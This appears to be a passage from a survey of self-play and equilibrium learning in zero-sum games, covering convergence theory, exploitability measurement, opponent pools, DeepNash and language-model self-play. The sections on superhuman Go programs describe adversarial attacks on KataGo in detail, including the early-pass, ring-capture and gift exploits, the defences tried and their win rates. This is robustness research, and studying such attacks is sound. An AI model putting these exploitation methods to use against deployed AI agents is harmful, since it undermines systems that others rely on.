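The theory in more recent work still does not cover the nonlinear function approximation used in practice. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) trains deep networks in its experiments but analyses only the linear case. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* leaves function approximation to future work.

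Optimism also works with linear models. *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (2021) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in d unknown parameters. Its method explores the game itself, without a simulator or a policy that already covers the states. After T steps, the method's regret nearly matches a lower bound of order dH√T, regardless of the number of states. But the method learns a model of the game and controls both players.

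### Neural networks

The theorems for neural networks cover either one learner in a Markov decision process or two learners in a game without states. For one learner, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* that the natural policy gradient converges to a globally optimal policy when the actor and critic are sufficiently wide two-layer networks. The proof assumes independent samples and requires the actor and critic to share an architecture and random initial weights, so that the critic can express the direction in which the actor should move.

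For two learners, *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies payoffs that are convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. The payoff is a term linear in each player's output, plus a strongly convex term for the minimiser, minus one for the maximiser. If the initial weights are random Gaussian and the players take gradient steps in turn, then with high probability the duality gap falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

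The proof has to show that the weights stay close to their initial values throughout training. Near those values, a small change in the weights can still move the outputs in any direction, which keeps the gradients informative. Keeping the weights close requires a network width that grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, whereas training a single network requires a width of order n. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, n³/d is ten million hidden units, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

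This setting includes regularised one-shot games but not general Markov games. The payoff V of a Markov game is not convex-concave in the two policies, even without neural networks. The theorem also requires a fixed set of training examples, but the states that two learners visit change with their policies. None of these theorems guarantees that two neural-network actor-critics converge to equilibrium in a Markov game with several states.

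## Neural-network self-play in practice

In self-play, a neural network learns a game by playing against itself or earlier copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that play Go, StarCraft and Stratego at an expert or superhuman level, but it violates nearly every assumption of the convergence theorems.

| Premise of the theorems | Neural-network self-play |
|---|---|
| Each state has its own probabilities, or features fit the advantages almost perfectly | All states share one set of weights, so learning in one state changes play in others |
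| The critic is exact, or its bias shrinks to zero | The critic is a network fitted to a limited stock of recent games |
| Play or restarts reach every state | Play goes where the current policies lead |
| Steps are so small that the opponent looks almost fixed | A few thousand large updates make up the whole run |

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, trained networks on five games with hidden moves or dice. At their default settings, PPO collects 1,024 steps of play between updates, so a run of 10 million steps makes about 9,800 updates. Cen and colleagues' bound for a discounted game with only 100 states came to 5.6 × 10¹⁴ updates. The largest of the five games has 27 million information states, each consisting of everything one player has seen so far, so a run can visit at most 37 per cent of them.

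The closest theorem for such games is in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024), which proves that the best policy in a run of self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium. However, identifying that policy requires measuring how exploitable each policy in the run is, which is hard in a large game.

### How training goes wrong

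The simplest form of self-play trains one player against a frozen opponent, then freezes that player and trains the other. In a game where each player picks H or T and the maximiser receives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, this process cycles. If the maximiser always picks H, the minimiser learns to pick T. The maximiser then learns T, the minimiser learns H, and the maximiser returns to H. Every new policy beats the latest opponent completely, so the training curves look excellent, but each policy also loses completely to a best response.

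Some networks, such as deep Q-networks (DQNs), cannot leave this circle because they always pick the action with the highest estimated value and so cannot randomise. Policy-gradient networks can randomise, but they tend to drift towards predictable play, as multiplicative weights does. A network that picks T once in 50 rounds also gets little data about T, so it is slow to learn that T has become the better action.

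A network may also lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer trains against, because new updates overwrite the shared weights. How much it loses depends on how far back its training data go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The program learned from a window of games that reached back through all the earlier rounds, and it still beat every earlier attacker.

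Old data help the policy retain what it learned earlier, but they bias the critic's estimates. Suppose the example game's maximiser always picks H, and the minimiser has just switched from always H to always T. The true value of this pair of policies has fallen from 2 to 0, but a critic fitted to equal numbers of games from before and after the switch estimates 1. Even fresh data may not be enough when players have private information. The 2026 paper *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* is about generalised advantage estimation, the formula PPO usually uses to turn the critic's errors into advantages.

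### Measuring exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of policies as half its duality gap, which is what a worst-case opponent earns on average if it plays each side half the time. The half-and-half pair in the example game has a duality gap of 0.333, so its exploitability is 0.167.

Computing exploitability exactly requires fixing each player's policy in turn and working backwards from the last decisions to find the opponent's best response. Until 2025, researchers mostly did this in tiny games, usually Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues released code that does it for games with 6 to 27 million information states in about 30 to 90 seconds per pair of policies. The code stores each policy by sequences of a player's own actions, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.

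Game size matters because small and large games test different abilities. A learner in Leduc hold'em revisits the same few situations and needs precise action probabilities in each, while a learner in a large game must play well in situations it has never seen.

In still larger games, researchers freeze the policy and train a new network to beat it. Ding used a DQN as the attacker in volleyball and Atari video games. In Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite a result by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 per cent of games when the copy played without look-ahead search, and in 65 per cent when it examined 800 positions per move. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players share the colours equally, the value of Go is one half, so the copy's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and 0.15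 with it.

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. In the example game, a maximiser who picks H half the time guarantees 0.667. An attacker that found only "always H" would concede 1, which is more than the game's value of 0.764, so the policy would look unexploitable. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, three of the nine versions of the Go program also looked unusually robust against the attackers trained to beat them. The last attacker then beat all nine, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

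The estimates can also be very noisy. *GARIP* (2026) trained fresh PPO attackers against policies for the Coin Game. The attackers' average return was −1.72 ± 2.22 against plain self-play and −0.04 ± 2.84 against a method that trains on past opponents. A lower return is better for the defender, but the spread across ten runs is larger than the difference between the two methods.

### Opponent pools and leagues

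One remedy for cycling is to train against many past opponents. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. In the matching game, the opponent's average contains both H and T, so the averages settle near one half while the latest policies keep switching. Double oracle also collects best responses, but it solves a matrix game over the collected policies and trains the next policy against the solution.

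Both methods provably converge when every best response is exact. With neural networks, computing each best response is a separate reinforcement learning problem, and the methods may need to solve very many of them.

The average also needs care in games with several rounds. To play it, a player draws one past policy at the start of each game and keeps to it. Suppose the example's minimiser draws "always H" with probability 0.276 and "always T" otherwise. A maximiser with a stationary policy can earn at most 0.764 against this mixture, but one with memory can earn 1. It picks T in the first round. If the minimiser also picks T, the maximiser earns 1 and the game ends. If the minimiser picks H, the maximiser knows it faces "always H" and picks H in every later round, which is worth 2, or 1 after discounting. The stationary equilibrium policy draws a fresh action in every round, so the maximiser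 learns nothing useful by watching it.

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, trained with a pool of players called the league. Its main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of past players, most often those that still beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league, and also joined the pool. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. Keeping old strategies in the pool guards against forgetting how to beat them. However, the pool protects only against strategies that some member has found, and a high rating against humans does not give an upper bound on exploitability.

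A pool can also be used for the opposite purpose, to win more against weak opponents than equilibrium play would. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a diverse pool of exploitable opponents and let it use information from previous hands. The agent learned to exploit weak opponents, including ones unlike those in the pool, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents.

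### DeepNash and a moving reference

DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues published in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which the players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. It uses no opponent pool. Its method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), changes the maximiser's reward to

r − τ·log(x(a|s)/x_ref(a|s)) + τ·log(y(b|s)/y_ref(b|s)),

where x_ref and y_ref are reference policies. The change penalises each player for leaving its own reference, and the game stays zero-sum. With uniform references, this is the entropy bonus from earlier sections. Once the policies settle, they become the new references, and the learning starts again.

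In the example's live state, with the value of future play fixed, moving the references brings the players closer to the equilibrium of the original game without lowering the temperature. With τ = 0.1 and uniform references, the players again settle on playing H with probabilities 0.417 and 0.361, and the duality gap is 0.035. With these policies as the new references and the same τ, the probabilities settle at 0.379 and 0.372, and the gap falls to 0.009.

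DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform where expert humans play Stratego. Its ranking, like AlphaStar's, measures strength against human players, not distance from equilibrium.

### Do the special methods beat plain policy gradients?

For a decade, researchers assumed that ordinary policy gradients fail in games with hidden information, and they built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation instead. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had only been run with bad settings. Their reason was the success of magnetic mirror descent, whose update, like PPO's, raises the expected payoff, rewards randomness and limits the size of each change.

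The experiments compared seven algorithms on five games: Liar's Dice with two dice, and two variants each of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex (a connection game) in which players cannot see each other's moves. Every algorithm used a network with three layers of 512 units and trained for 10 million steps. The first stage tested 50 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and game, with three runs each. The second stage ran the five best settings ten more times each with new random seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not inflate the results. The 7,000 runs took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

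| Algorithm | Based on | Exact exploitability after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Regularised policy gradient | Lowest overall, and similar to one another |
| R-NaD | Moving reference | Close in some cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close in some cases, usually higher |
| Policy-space response oracles | Double oracle | Mostly poor, with occasional success in one Hex variant |
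| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Poor in all five games |

Exploitability here runs from 0 to 1. For the double-oracle method, the median over the 50 settings was above 0.98 in each of the four board games, so a worst-case opponent would beat half of those policies nearly every time. Rudolph and colleagues also trained each best response for longer, but the method's results did not improve.

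The strongest methods were still far from equilibrium. The magnetic mirror descent runs reached an approximate exploitability of around 0.14 in the classical version of hidden tic-tac-toe. If no game were drawn, a worst-case opponent would win 57 per cent of games against such a policy. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores the whole strategy in a table reached 0.0004 in the same game after 512 passes. Stratego is too large for such a table, which is why neural networks are used there.

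The weight of the entropy bonus strongly affected the results. Weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best averages, while seven widely used software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. In matrix games, a bonus that is too small for the step size does not stop the outward drift. Earlier comparisons may have run into the same problem by using PPO settings suited to a single learner.

Rudolph and colleagues present their findings as evidence but do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their games resemble one another, they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that these games need little or no exploration. It provides longer games with rare rewards, in which exploitability can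 be computed exactly, and starts some training games from positions in a data set. With these starts, regularised policy gradients reached low exploitability within a fixed budget.

Such restarts help with coverage but can shift the equilibrium when information is hidden. Suppose a poker player who bets is bluffing one time in four, but half the bets in the data set are bluffs. A learner who starts from those positions learns to call too often. In Go, where both players see everything, the best move in a position does not depend on how play got there. The paper identifies this kind of bias in hidden-information games and offers a way to reduce it.

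### Averaging the network's own past

Several methods from 2026 replace the uniform reference with a running average of the learner's own policy or weights. *EMAgnet* (2026) adds this to PPO. The resulting method did about as well as the methods it was compared with on one of three small games and better on the other two. When every decision also included a "forfeit" action worse than any normal outcome, it reached the lowest exploitability in all three games. An entropy bonus rewards a player for putting some probability on forfeiting, whereas an average of past policies soon stops including it.

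*GARIP* moves its reference in a similar way. In Leduc hold'em, its exact exploitability was 0.074, compared with 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for magnetic mirror descent, all at default settings. The advantage disappeared when each method used its best settings, so comparisons that do not tune every method are weak evidence about which is better.

A running average of weights is also practical to deploy, unlike the average policies of earlier sections, because networks from nearby points in a single run differ little. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the averaged network was consistently stronger than the latest one. Their agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, learned with plain policy gradients and only the final win or loss as its reward. After seven days of training on four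 graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) combined self-play with search during play in a Stratego program called Ataraxos. The program beat the most decorated human player by a large margin and used orders of magnitude less computation than earlier programs. Neither result bounds exploitability, and a program that beats the best humans can still be highly exploitable, as the Go programs were.

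### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that self-play agents can lose to opponents that barely play the game. In one of their simulated contests between humanoid robots, a runner has to get past a blocker. They held the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, which learned to collapse on the ground in an odd posture. The runner often fell over without any contact. It did better against this attack when it could not see the blocker's position. These robots were far from human ability, so the attacks might have exploited an ordinary lack of skill.

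Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Go is a turn-based zero-sum Markov game, so it has a deterministic equilibrium, and cycling around a mixed strategy cannot explain any failure. One output of KataGo's network suggests moves, like an actor, and another estimates the chance of winning, like a critic. A tree search uses both to look ahead and find a better move, and the network learns to imitate the search. This resembles policy iteration, with search as the greedy step.

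The attacker played training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the weights. Its first opponents were weak early versions of KataGo, followed by stronger ones and then by versions that searched more.

The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

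Wang and colleagues then attacked the repaired program and found a deeper flaw. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When searching 4,096 positions per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the attacker at that setting. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.473 out of a maximum of 0.5.

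More search helped only partly, because the search relies on the same faulty estimates. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single scale of strength can rank all of them. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games without computer help. He won even when the bot started with nine extra stones. The same approach has beaten several other Go programs.

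The bounds for policy iteration help explain how this can happen. They scale with either the critic's largest error in any state or its average error times a concentrability coefficient. Self-play keeps the average error small over the positions it visits, but it rarely produces rings, so the critic's errors in positions with rings go almost uncorrected. An attacker who can steer play towards a ring can win by exploiting such an error.

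### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with rings. An attacker that builds a ring in every game reaches such positions about 1,250 times as often as self-play starts from them. The new KataGo nevertheless defeated the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, and the attacker recovered.

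Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, the program and the attacker trained in turn for nine rounds, and 18 per cent of the program's games were against the latest attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates positions by building up from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results and those from the first attack.

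| Version of the program | Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring positions in training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring positions in training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
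| May 2024 | Ring positions in training | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Training against attackers | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Training against attackers | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New architecture | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing the stone it expected in return. This attack weakened faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more.

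Every defence increased the computation needed for an attack, but none made attacks impossible. The new attacker against the nine-round program used less than 5 per cent of the program's training computation, but won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions. The ninth attacker won 42 per cent against the same program even when it searched 16 times as many positions, so a test using only the new attacker at 4,096 positions would have made the program seem nearly safe.

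Defending against one known attack took little computation, and the main difficulty was finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the program. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same habits. They suggest trying opponent pools or DeepNash's method in Go, but leave this to future work.

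### The state of Go in 2026

The newest network in these published attacks dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since become much stronger. The KataGo training site records a switch to a larger network for self-play in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes a later release based on transformers. Neither source addresses the ring attack. KataGo's official ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure how well a network does against an attacker. The published work has not tested whether the newest networks resist a freshly trained attacker.

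Human results in 2026 are weak evidence on this point. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by keeping the position simple and protecting that lead, which tested ordinary playing strength.

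In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing deliberately strange moves, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His claim fits the earlier attacks, but he gave no win rates and did not say which versions of the programs he meant.

### Language models playing each other

Researchers also train language models on zero-sum games, usually to improve general reasoning, and the games provide practice without human-written answers. *SPIRAL* (2025) has a model play both sides of multi-turn language games and updates it by reinforcement learning on the outcome. This improved both game play and scores on reasoning benchmarks across different kinds of model. Training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept improving the model because the opponent became harder to beat as the model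 learned.

Not all methods called self-play use a zero-sum game. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several variants. In SPIN (2024), a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones. In another method, a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades. SPAG (2024) does use a zero-sum game, Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word. *GameSmith* (2026) synthesises new games for zero-sum self-play.

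Benchmark scores and win rates do not measure distance from equilibrium. A model could get better at reasoning while its play remained easy to exploit, as KataGo's play did at a far higher level of skill. Computing an exact best response is infeasible in an open-ended language game because a move can be any text, so the best available measure would be a lower bound on exploitability from a trained attacker.

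*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability by using games small enough to calculate it exactly. The model sees a payoff table and writes a strategy for each player. Its reward is 1 minus the pair's normalized duality gap, which is the gap divided by twice the range of payoffs. Training uses tables with two or three actions per player, and tests use up to 20.

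This reward can be high even for rough answers. In the matrix game for the example's live state, the half-and-half pair scores 0.90, a pair that always picks H scores 0.50, and the equilibrium scores 1. A model with an average reward of 0.90 may therefore have learned little more than to spread its probabilities evenly.

The training is also not self-play, because one model proposes both strategies and is rewarded when the pair is close to equilibrium. The paper reports that if each answer were instead scored as both the row player and the column player, the gradients would cancel. In a zero-sum game, one role's gain is the other's loss, so adding the two scores leaves little or nothing to learn from when both roles share the same weights.
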